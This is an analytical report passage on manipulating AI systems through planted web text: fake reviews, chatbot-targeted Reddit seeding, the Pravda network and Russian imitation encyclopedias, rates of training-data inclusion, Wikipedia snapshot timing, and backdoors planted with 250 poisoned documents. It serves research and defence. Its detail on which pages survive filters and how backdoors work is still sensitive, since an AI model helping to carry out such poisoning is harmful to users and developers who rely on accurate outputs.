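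Some systems summarize the good and bad points separately. *Large-Scale and Multi-Perspective Opinion Summarization with Diverse Review Subsets* (2023) describes one that draws its list of drawbacks from negative reviews alone. Every negative review of the kettle is planted, so its list for the kettle would contain only the nickel claim.

A general-purpose chatbot given all 20 reviews follows no such fixed rule, and its summary may depend on their order. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that position had no consistent effect when two models summarised 500 or 1,000 comments.

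A model's summary can also change buying decisions when none of the reviews are planted. ScienceBlog reports a study of 70 people in which those who read a model's summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. A test of planted reviews therefore has to compare a summary that includes them with a summary of the genuine reviews, rather than with the reviews themselves.

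### Shopping assistants

Amazon's assistant, Rufus, also draws on customer reviews. The security firm Tenable warns that sellers could manipulate those reviews to steer Rufus's recommendations, but the warning is not based on a measured effect.

Purchased five-star reviews could plausibly change which products AI shopping agents choose, because they raise a product's rating. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied ratings, prices, product order and short persuasive messages, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes the resulting shifts in the agents' choices as large and predictable. However, the experiment did not vary the written reviews, and how often a few planted reviews change what an assistant recommends remains poorly measured.

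### Forum posts written for chatbots

Reddit attracts marketers because chatbots use it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both have agreements giving them real-time access to Reddit's data.

In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about self-experimentation, said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly flooding it with posts meant to influence chatbots, as 404 Media reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The moderators banned separate posts on both subjects and moved discussion into weekly threads. One moderator later described a thread in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After other accounts replied, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking.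 The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* also names RedRover, a company that openly advertises placing brands on Reddit to change AI search results. There is therefore good evidence that firms are trying to do this, but the evidence that they succeed comes mostly from case studies by marketers, who have services to sell.

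A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a client is weak evidence that a campaign worked. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, repeating each question three times, and the recommended products often changed between repeats. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini had on average 5.4% of their cited websites in common. An agency that checks one chatbot once before a campaign and once afterwards could easily see an improvement it did not cause.

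*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that spread fabricated reviews, rankings and testimonials for a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Because the product didn't exist, the planted text must have caused these recommendations, but the episode doesn't show how often such planting works.

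### Thirteen words on one page

The best controlled test of forum seeding is by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. For each topic, they picked the user-written page that an agent's searches returned most often. They then intercepted the search results and, without posting anything on the live web, added about 13 words promoting an invented brand to the short extract from that page.

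The agents named the invented brand in 22% to 37% of all reports. They named it in 38% to 51% of reports when the search returned the altered extract, and never when it did not. Longer text at the end of full Reddit threads worked about as well once retrieved, at 30% to 53%, though it made up less than 4% of what the agents read.

How often planted text succeeded depended heavily on the topic. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in most reports written with access to the planted text, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

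These figures probably overstate what a real advertiser could expect. The researchers chose topics on which forum advice is common, and their text never had to get past a moderator. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models with a different method and got at most 27% from a single altered page. Commercial products also differ widely in how much they rely on forums. On the same 176 questions, 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research went to user-written sites, compared with 3 of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent.

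### False facts and bought opinions

A laboratory can test whether Brennick's kettle releases nickel, but no such test can show which kettle is "the best kettle for a small kitchen". A chatbot that writes "reviewers love this kettle" may describe the reviews accurately even if the seller paid for half of them. It would still mislead readers by suggesting that the reviewers were ordinary customers.

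Chatbots often recommend products without mentioning reviewers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT's answers that recommended a product stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's. This wording replaces a claim about what customers think, which someone could check, with a preference that nobody can score as true or false.

Measures of fairness don't solve this. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes an evaluation in which people see a set of reviews and the positive and negative opinions that software extracted from them, then identify which opinions a summary mentions. By that standard, a summary of the kettle's reviews that left out the planted complaints would be less fair.

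Researchers can measure the effect of planted text by comparing answers with and without it, as the Cornell team did, without deciding which product is best. The FTC also avoids judging opinions, since its rule covers only whether the reviewer exists, used the product and described the experience accurately. A summariser usually can't check these things, because the text of a review doesn't show who paid for it.

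## The Pravda network and other mass publishing aimed at AI models

Editors and moderators can remove text planted on Wikipedia or Reddit. Propagandists who run their own websites avoid this and can publish as much as their software can produce, though few people will visit or trust an unknown site. The best-known operation of this kind is the Pravda network, a set of automated sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network has no link to the Russian news outlets that share the name.

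### How the sites work

Software copies items from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and posts them on the sites, which do no reporting of their own. Each site usually targets a country or a language, though some target NATO or the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, examines the 25 Telegram channels cited most by the five sites aimed at readers in Spain. At least a third of the channels' posts ended up on one of those sites. The channels also drew on about 1,200 others, so a claim from a single channel can appear in many places with no obvious sign of a common origin.

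VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the operation in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 related sites, which the agency studied between September and December 2023. The sites first covered local news from Russian and Ukrainian towns. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine. Only five of the 193 sites belonged to what researchers now call the Pravda network, the part aimed at audiences abroad.

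The Pravda network expanded significantly within weeks of the French report that publicized it, according to *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) from EDMO, a European group of fact-checkers and researchers. By June 2024 it had grown from five web addresses to 59. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, counted 182 addresses leading to 97 distinct sites.

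DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) ties the network to an IT company in Crimea. DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A Czech article, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, names the company's founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Simferopol whose earlier work included search engine optimisation. The European Union sanctioned him in July 2025. His biography comes from EK Stratcom Centre, which isn't a neutral source because it is a group of Russian exiles who advise Western governments.

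### How much they publish, and for whom

American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, the most quoted figure for its output. Many reports give this as the total for 2024, but it is a yearly rate estimated from a few days in early 2025. Researchers picked ten sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average, 213 articles, up to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is imprecise because the ten sites differed so much. The Guinea-Bissau site published 3 articles and the Serbian-language site 1,112. The researchers thought their figure was too low, because the site about the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

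Other counts also point to rapid growth up to mid-2025. The think tank ISD put the output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, according to the European news site Pulse-Z. The 2024 rate would give about 2.2 million articles for the year, well short of 3.6 million. The Finnish company CheckFirst, which collects articles directly from the sites, had 3.7 million when it and DFRLab launched the public dashboard described in DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*. CheckFirst has since reported more than 15 million, from 88 sites in 47 languages. All of these figures count postings, and the same story often appears on many sites, so the number of different stories must be much smaller.

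Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The web analytics firm SimilarWeb estimated that pravda-en.com had 955 visitors a month and the NATO site 1,006, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The first figure probably understates the English readership, because pravda-en.com is an old address that the network had been redirecting visitors from. This doesn't apply to the NATO site, whose address was current.

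### The case for "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network publishes thousands of articles a day but has few human readers. The American Sunlight Project argued that the articles are intended for machines. It called the practice LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it. In a later post, *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalled that it got the idea because the sites were so hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling.

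The original report said only that the network "may have been" built to flood language models, and it offered two other explanations. One was mass saturation, which means putting pro-Russian content in as many places as possible. The other was the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a claim because they see it repeatedly, especially from apparently separate sources.

Supporters of the grooming theory also point to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. He argued in a talk in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the talk as a sign of intent. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*, uses files hacked from Dougan's systems to describe his financiers and his extensive work for Russia. But Dougan is known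 for a different disinformation campaign. The EK Stratcom Centre thinks he probably had some part in the Pravda network's influence on AI, though that doesn't show that Shevchenko built the sites on his advice.

Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, points out that Russia has no globally competitive model of its own, so it can shape what Western chatbots say only through the text they draw on. This gives Moscow a possible motive for such a network, but doesn't show that the Pravda network exists for that purpose.

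### Cheaper explanations

According to Centrum.cz, 41 new domains went live between April and December 2022, all marked with the code "ZOV", after letters that Russian forces painted on their vehicles. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so those sites probably weren't planned to groom chatbots, although the expansion of 2024 and 2025 could have had a new purpose.

Search engines are a more likely original target. VIGINUM had already noted that the sites were trying to optimise for search, which was part of Shevchenko's trade. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) draws attention to the sites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers where they may go, and to their sitemaps, which list pages for crawlers to collect. This setup helps AI developers' crawlers, but it is also standard for any website that wants to appear in Google, so it doesn't show which purpose the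 owner had in mind. The difference may not matter much for chatbots that search the web, since a page that ranks well in people's search results is more likely to reach the chatbot too.

DFRLab also lists getting around sanctions among the network's aims. The EU has banned RT and several other Russian state outlets, but a German reader who can't open RT may still find its stories on a Pravda site.

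The poor design and huge volume could also result from automation. Once someone has written software that copies and translates Telegram posts, publishing another thousand articles costs almost nothing, and they can leave it running without any larger strategy. Sites made this way would be unpleasant to use whether or not anyone had chatbots in mind. The American Sunlight Project, for instance, found nothing specific to the Basque Country on the site for Basque speakers.

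The network may also publish so much in order to impress whoever pays for it. Padding output is common in the influence business, and leaked files from another Russian contractor list many monthly quotas and view counts. This is a guess about the Pravda network, because no comparable internal reports from it have become public.

Some features of the network fit the grooming theory poorly. The sites post many copies of the same stories, and developers commonly delete such copies before training. Translation partly gets around this, because the Estonian and Turkish versions of a story share few words. The sites also try to attract human readers. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, found that the German site invites visitors to subscribe to its channel on Max, a Russian messaging app.

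The public evidence doesn't justify the confidence of DFRLab's April 2026 statement that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models. The network most likely began as a cheap way to spread banned content and win search traffic. Its operators then came to see influence on chatbots as an added benefit, perhaps after Western researchers had publicly described it as the network's purpose. This account, including the role of the researchers, is speculative, but it fits the dates better than the idea that the network was built for language models from the start.

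### Links from Wikipedia and Community Notes

A site with few visitors benefits a good deal when a trusted page links to it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint study by DFRLab and CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write under other people's posts, often cited Pravda sites as sources. A note meant to correct a misleading post may therefore send readers to Russian state media.

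The organisations behind the study conclude more than the links establish. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* describes the operation as succeeding in polluting both Wikipedia and language models. The Atlantic Council describes Western audiences' exposure to Kremlin messages through chatbots trained on Wikipedia as a direct consequence. But when developers turn a Wikipedia article into training text, they generally keep the sentences and drop the URLs in the footnotes. A Pravda footnote can therefore affect what a model learns if the editor also wrote the Pravda page's claim into the article. If the article's sentence is accurate and only its footnote is bad, the model learns something true.

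The links also don't show who added them. An editor looking for a source for a Russian official's statement might find a copy on a site that looks like a regional news portal and cite it in good faith. To find a campaign, someone would have to examine the accounts that added the links, as volunteers do in sockpuppet investigations.

Any Wikipedia editor can replace a Pravda footnote with a better one, and administrators can blacklist a domain so that nobody can save a new link to it. But the work is never quite finished, because the network has changed its web addresses several times. The American Sunlight Project distinguishes four phases, with old addresses redirecting to new ones, and a blacklist made for one phase would miss the next.

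ISD's *Link by link: hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* reports that hundreds of pages outside Wikipedia also link to the network. These links can bring in readers and may improve the sites' search ranking. Joseph Bodnar, a senior researcher at ISD quoted by Pulse-Z, said that the network is "playing a numbers game" and has saturated the internet enough to reach real people who research topics related to Russia. This might be the best description of the strategy, and it could hold even if the operators never chose between targeting people and targeting machines.

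### What NDR found on the German site

The German public broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the network's German site in 2026. Its data journalist Katharina Bews concluded that the articles were written mainly for chatbots. According to Centrum.cz, which relays the findings, the site started in June 2023 and published more than 800,000 articles in three years. About 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Some belonged to Russian state media, and others had names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". The articles praised Russia or portrayed Germany as being in economic collapse, and some contained invented events, faked photographs or translation mistakes.

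According to the same article, the site was publishing about 100 articles a day in June 2026. Eight hundred thousand articles over three years averages about 730 a day, so output must have fallen steeply by then, unless one of the figures is wrong. A fall would be hard to reconcile with the usual description of the network as always growing.

Chatbots cited the network in 2 of NDR's 30 queries. With so few queries, the true rate for questions like these could be from about 1% to 22%. ISD has also found that popular chatbots rarely cite Pravda sites. Neither result rules out influence, because a chatbot can repeat the network's claims without citing it. But the results are some evidence that publishing 800,000 articles has not made the network a regular source for German answers.

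The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give users across the EU at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. The group multiplied each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, used Google Trends to estimate how much of that interest concerned Ukraine, converted visits into answers, and then estimated how many of those answers were Russian-influenced. An error at any step carries through to the total. The first step assumes one visit per user a month, which is surely too few. The last step is even less reliable, since audits disagree widely about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims (33% of answers in NewsGuard's test, 5% in one by academic researchers). An answer can also be Russian-influenced without any connection to the network.

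### The Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopedias

Evidence of intent is much stronger for a different Russian operation, run by the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its propaganda work. In 2024 an FBI agent testified that the SDA worked under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration. A set of its internal files leaked in 2026, and the Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian outlet, was the first to report on some of them. On 22 May, Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) relayed findings by the German news site t-online. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, by Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), followed on 27 May, and Bloomberg published Baker and Bengani's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026) in June.

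The files look genuine. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studied an earlier and larger SDA leak, told t-online he had little doubt about them, according to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address. But most of the 73 files carry no SDA logo, and Laine and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a plan came from the agency, the presidential administration or someone else.

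One file, "Projects 2026", describes eight projects. The exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky published an English translation on his blog. Two are "self-populating knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia, in effect copies of Wikipedia with selected articles rewritten. A third is a fake think tank. The file lists both finished work and monthly targets, and some news reports did not clearly distinguish the two.

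| Project | Done, according to the file | Monthly targets | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German encyclopedia | Servers running, website shells made, over 200,000 pages in the database | Edit 100 articles, promote 200 in search engines, "train" 6 AI platforms | No site named in the file |
| Armenian encyclopedia | The same, with over 50,000 pages | The same | Three Wikipedia-style sites, since suspended |
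| Think tank | English site launched | 230 texts across four sites | A site called the World Center for Strategic Studies |

The file places the 200,000 German pages in a database that staff were still assembling, so it doesn't show that anyone could read them online. If the German project followed the Armenian plan, nearly all the pages would be ordinary Wikipedia articles that nobody at the agency had touched. At 100 edits a month, staff would rewrite 1,200 articles in a year, or 0.6% of the collection. The untouched articles, on subjects such as rivers and football clubs, would make the site look like a real encyclopedia. A small share of rewritten articles can still matter if they are widely read. The Armenian plan called for staff to track which pages drew the most readers and insert their material there. The pages changed in Ruwiki, the openly pro-government copy of Russian Wikipedia,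 had also attracted far more than their share of readers.

The target for AI is the vaguest part of the plan. The file calls for "'Training' 6 AI platforms on the edited articles — 500 per month". Deutschlandfunk read the 500 as new pages and Watson read them as edited articles, but neither reading fits a plan for only 100 edits a month. The number may count repetitions, such as entering the same articles into several chatbots. An outside agency can't train ChatGPT directly. Its staff could paste articles into conversations, which would have little effect on the answers other users get, or publish the articles and wait for crawlers and search engines to find them. The file doesn't specify the method, and the quotation marks around "training" suggest that its writer knew the word was inexact.

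The plan is more specific about search engines, where it promises to promote articles through "behavioral factors". Russian search marketers use this term for signals such as clicks and time spent on a page, which firms often fake. If this worked, it would also help the articles reach chatbots that search the web.

The agency's claims about finished work also call for some caution. The file's metadata gives a creation date of 15 January 2026, and the text describes the English think-tank site as launched. But Laine and colleagues found that the World Center for Strategic Studies didn't register its web address until 30 March. Staff may have updated the file later or moved the site from another address, or the agency may have reported a launch that hadn't happened yet, as contractors with quotas sometimes do.

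The Armenian encyclopedia got furthest, as far as outsiders can tell. Baker and Bengani found three sites registered in January with Russian-language pages copied from Wikipedia. One site's article on the Armenian diaspora omitted the original's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Other sites connected to the agency credited pictures to this encyclopedia, which gave it incoming links, though the same pictures were available on Wikipedia or from photo agencies. The proposal's goal was 5,000 visitors a day within three months. The hosting company suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election, and Baker and Bengani report no case of a chatbot using them.

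This shows that by early 2026 at least one Kremlin contractor had included AI models in its work plan, whether or not it could carry out the plan. It doesn't settle the argument about the Pravda network, which different people run. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last, because without many editors they soon go out of date. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, worries most about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few fluent staff to notice a bad source before it gets into the training data.

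## What share of planted text reaches a training set

In an analysis called HalfLife, Graf and colleagues applied their formula for inclusion probability to estimate how much planted text survives when someone uses software to post comments under other people's articles. In the kettle example, the agency would post the nickel claim under thousands of recipes and local news stories, without knowing which of those pages a developer will later use.

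### From comment to training set

The researchers posted nothing on real websites. They took saved pages from a Common Crawl archive from the end of 2025 and replaced existing comments with planted ones, which averaged about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the steps that produced Olmo 3's web data, and multiplied three rates:

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

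In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived extraction, in which a program turns a page's code into plain text and discards menus and other clutter. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the filters.

At this rate, someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 planted comments into the training set. The figure of 250 comes from experiments with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. A false claim that doesn't depend on a trigger might therefore need a different number.

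| Stage | What it removes | Share that survives | Left of 190,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a comment section | Pages with nowhere to comment | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction | Comments that the program discards as clutter | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocklisted sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Language filter | Pages that aren't in English | 40.4% | 540 |
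| Quality filter | Pages with a low score for their topic | 47.1% | 250 |

The figure of 190,000 overstates the work required because it counts pages picked at random, about 97% of which have no comment section. Someone who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,500 successful comments. Choosing English-language pages would lower the number further, since the language filter mostly removes pages in other languages.

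But posting is also harder in practice than in the simulation. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, as the paper's wording suggests, a campaign limited to pages that don't would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would need to try about 820,000 pages. The simulation also replaced comments that were already public, so the planted comments never had to get past a spam filter or a moderator.

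### Filters score the whole page

A planted comment passes or fails with the page around it, because the filters score whole documents and a 37-word comment barely changes the score of a long article. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 0.003 for quality, nearly 300 times the threshold for the page's topic.

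Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, did not significantly increase their survival. This fits the idea that survival depends more on the page than on the wording.

The simulation's early filtering looks realistic. The rule-based and language filters together kept about 12% of the test pages, close to the 15% of all pages that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3.

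### Copies and rewritten pages

Deduplication, the deletion of copied pages, had no effect on the planted comments because each page has a different article above the comment. Planted comments are therefore more likely to survive deduplication than the Pravda network's repeated stories.

However, HalfLife drew its pages from a single crawl, while Olmo 3 combined 104. When the crawls contained several nearly identical versions of a page, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent. If a moderator deletes the nickel comment before a later crawl, the clean version should therefore usually replace the earlier one, but if nobody deletes it, the comment stays.

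Some developers give copied text extra weight. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages other than English. Its developers kept one copy of each page and recorded how many they had found. They then repeated some pages up to ten times, favouring those whose number of copies was linked to a high pass rate in their filters. In most languages they checked, pages with no copies or a huge number of them passed less often. A false story on a moderate number of sites could therefore gain weight in such a collection, while one on thousands of sites probably wouldn't.

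Developers sometimes also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 pages. Planted text that depended on exact wording survived much less often, in 6.7% of pages for a trigger phrase and 1.2% for strings of random characters. Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against ordinary false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a claim's meaning. If a developer rewrote every page, the inclusion probability for such a claim would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

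### Why advertisements fail

Advertising is another way to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and the advertisements load only when a browser runs that code.

Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but usually with a separate frame whose text doesn't become part of the page. Just under 6% contained readable text, which the researchers checked manually and found to be either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, with nothing from advertisers.

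The test left out sponsored articles, which the website publishes as part of its own page. A crawler can save them like any other article, so the low-quality news sites that sell coverage to paid Wikipedia editors could also supply training text.

### One pipeline among many

The 0.13% estimate is based only on Olmo 3's tools, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the major AI companies may use different crawlers and filters.

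Whether planted text reaches a training set can depend on which program extracts the text from crawled pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three common extraction programs and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one program. A planted comment could therefore reach one developer's training set and miss another's, even if both started from the same crawl. Li and colleagues recommend keeping every page that survives with any of the programs, which gave them up to 71% more text but would probably let in more planted comments too.

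Developers can also choose whether to keep comments. The documentation for two of these programs, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* and Trafilatura's *Core functions*, lists a setting for comment sections, and Trafilatura includes them by default. Olmo 3's developers used Resiliparse, and FineWeb's used Trafilatura. Because the rate depends so much on such choices, 0.13% is best treated as a rough guide, and another developer's rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

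### Wikipedia snapshots

A false sentence on Wikipedia is much more likely to reach a training set than a comment on a web page. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots, and many developers train models on them. Ettinger and colleagues removed only pages of 25 words or fewer from the snapshot used for Olmo 3. The first stage of training then used about 4.2 million of the remaining 6.7 million documents, which include pages from Wikibooks, a sister project. If the selection was random, a sentence in the snapshot had roughly a 64% chance of being included. A comment already posted on a web page had about a 4% chance. The Wikipedia article could also enter the training set through the web crawl.

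To reach a training set through a Wikipedia snapshot, a planted sentence has to be in the article when the article is copied. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this could happen even if volunteers reverted the sentence quickly, since a correction made even five minutes after the copying is too late. In 2022 the copying was regular enough for an outsider to predict roughly when it would reach a given article.

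The researchers made no edits themselves. They used 18 months of edit history to measure how long reverted edits had stayed up, and found that about a third had lasted more than half an hour. From this and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that well-timed edits would have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Nobody could have made such edits across the whole encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. For a single article, though, the estimate may be too low, since it is based on only one attempt.

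The 6.5% applies to edits that volunteers catch and revert. The covert campaigns on Wikipedia mostly relied on edits that looked acceptable or that nobody could remove, and these need no special timing. Timing would matter more to someone planting a crude falsehood on a closely watched page.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia acknowledged it. They suggested copying articles in a random order, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors' corrections could be added first. They estimated that a one-day delay would have let volunteers catch about 90% of the edits they eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. The paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either idea.

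The way companies collect Wikipedia's text has clearly changed. In slides from July 2025, Wikimedia attributed 35% of its page views to bots that crawl all its projects, and paying companies can now follow revisions live. A crawler on the live site can still pick up a short-lived falsehood, but the time of its visit is probably harder to predict than the time of an official snapshot.

### How much weight Wikipedia gets

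Wikipedia's share of training text has shrunk. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset, according to Carlini and colleagues. In Dolma 3, the pool of documents behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 0.067% of documents and 0.04% of the text.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, a million attempts would put about 1,300 planted comments into the training set, far fewer than Wikipedia's millions of articles. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than all of Wikipedia, but planting that many would require trying to comment on every page in the crawl.

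The first stage of Olmo 3's training gave Wikipedia no extra weight, leaving it at 0.04% of the text. In the shorter second stage, Ettinger and colleagues used questions and answers generated from Wikipedia passages for 3.0% of the text. These came to 3.0 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the first stage. A false sentence in a passage could therefore appear in training as the correct answer to a practice question.

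Reddit got even more weight in the second stage, at 5.9%. The developers chose forums on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. The agency's thread about kettles probably wouldn't qualify, but a planted claim in a forum about medicine or history might.

### Why smaller languages are more exposed

A few planted pages are a tiny fraction of English web text, but many other languages have very little text on the web. Penedo and colleagues collected text for 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 474 of these had more than 1,000 documents. In each of the others, ten planted pages would make up about 1% of the collection or more. Making up 1% of Olmo 3's English web pages would take more than 30 million.

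Wikipedia also matters much more in these languages. In 70% of the combinations, over half the documents came from websites related to Wikipedia or the Bible. Penedo and colleagues used each language's Wikipedia, where one existed, to set some of their filters, so pages that resemble Wikipedia articles may be more likely to pass them.

The smallest collections probably have little effect on what most chatbot users read. The risk is more serious in languages with millions of speakers but few Wikipedia editors. Carlini and colleagues repeated their snapshot estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to manipulate than English, mainly because smaller editions took less time to copy, which made the timing of their snapshots more predictable. The median estimate was 8.2% of articles and the highest was 25.3%. Spanish, Danish and Italian were about as exposed as English.

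A multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on 104 language editions of Wikipedia, so for many of those languages the model had no other text to dilute a slanted edition. A group that controls an edition also doesn't need to time its edits to a snapshot. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia, for example, could keep their version of history in every snapshot for about a decade.

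## How much false text in training changes what a model says

If a planted claim gets through a developer's filters, whether it changes the finished model depends on how much planted text the model is trained on and what the rest of the training set contains about the same subject. In an October 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but a backdoor is much easier to plant than a false belief about something well known.

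### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

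The researchers scored the output by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

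The pattern held for a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German. It also held when Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language trigger. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic instruction tuning.

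### Why a known fact is harder to change

In training, the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it. The other 260 billion tokens don't weaken that association, and neither does adding more clean text, because none of it contains the trigger.

False claims about a well-known fact compete with plenty of correct text. If 250 planted pages named Marseille as the capital of France and 50,000 ordinary pages named Paris, the false version would make up about 0.5% of the training text on the question, and training would still overwhelmingly favour Paris.

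The nickel claim about the Brennick kettle falls somewhere between the two. If only 20 genuine pages discuss whether the kettle is safe, 250 planted ones would make up 93% of the text on that question. An obscure product may therefore be almost as vulnerable as a trigger phrase, although general text about kettles and nickel would still have some influence. The number of planted pages needed to change a belief depends on how much the web already says about it, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to beliefs in general.

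### Measuring what a model believes

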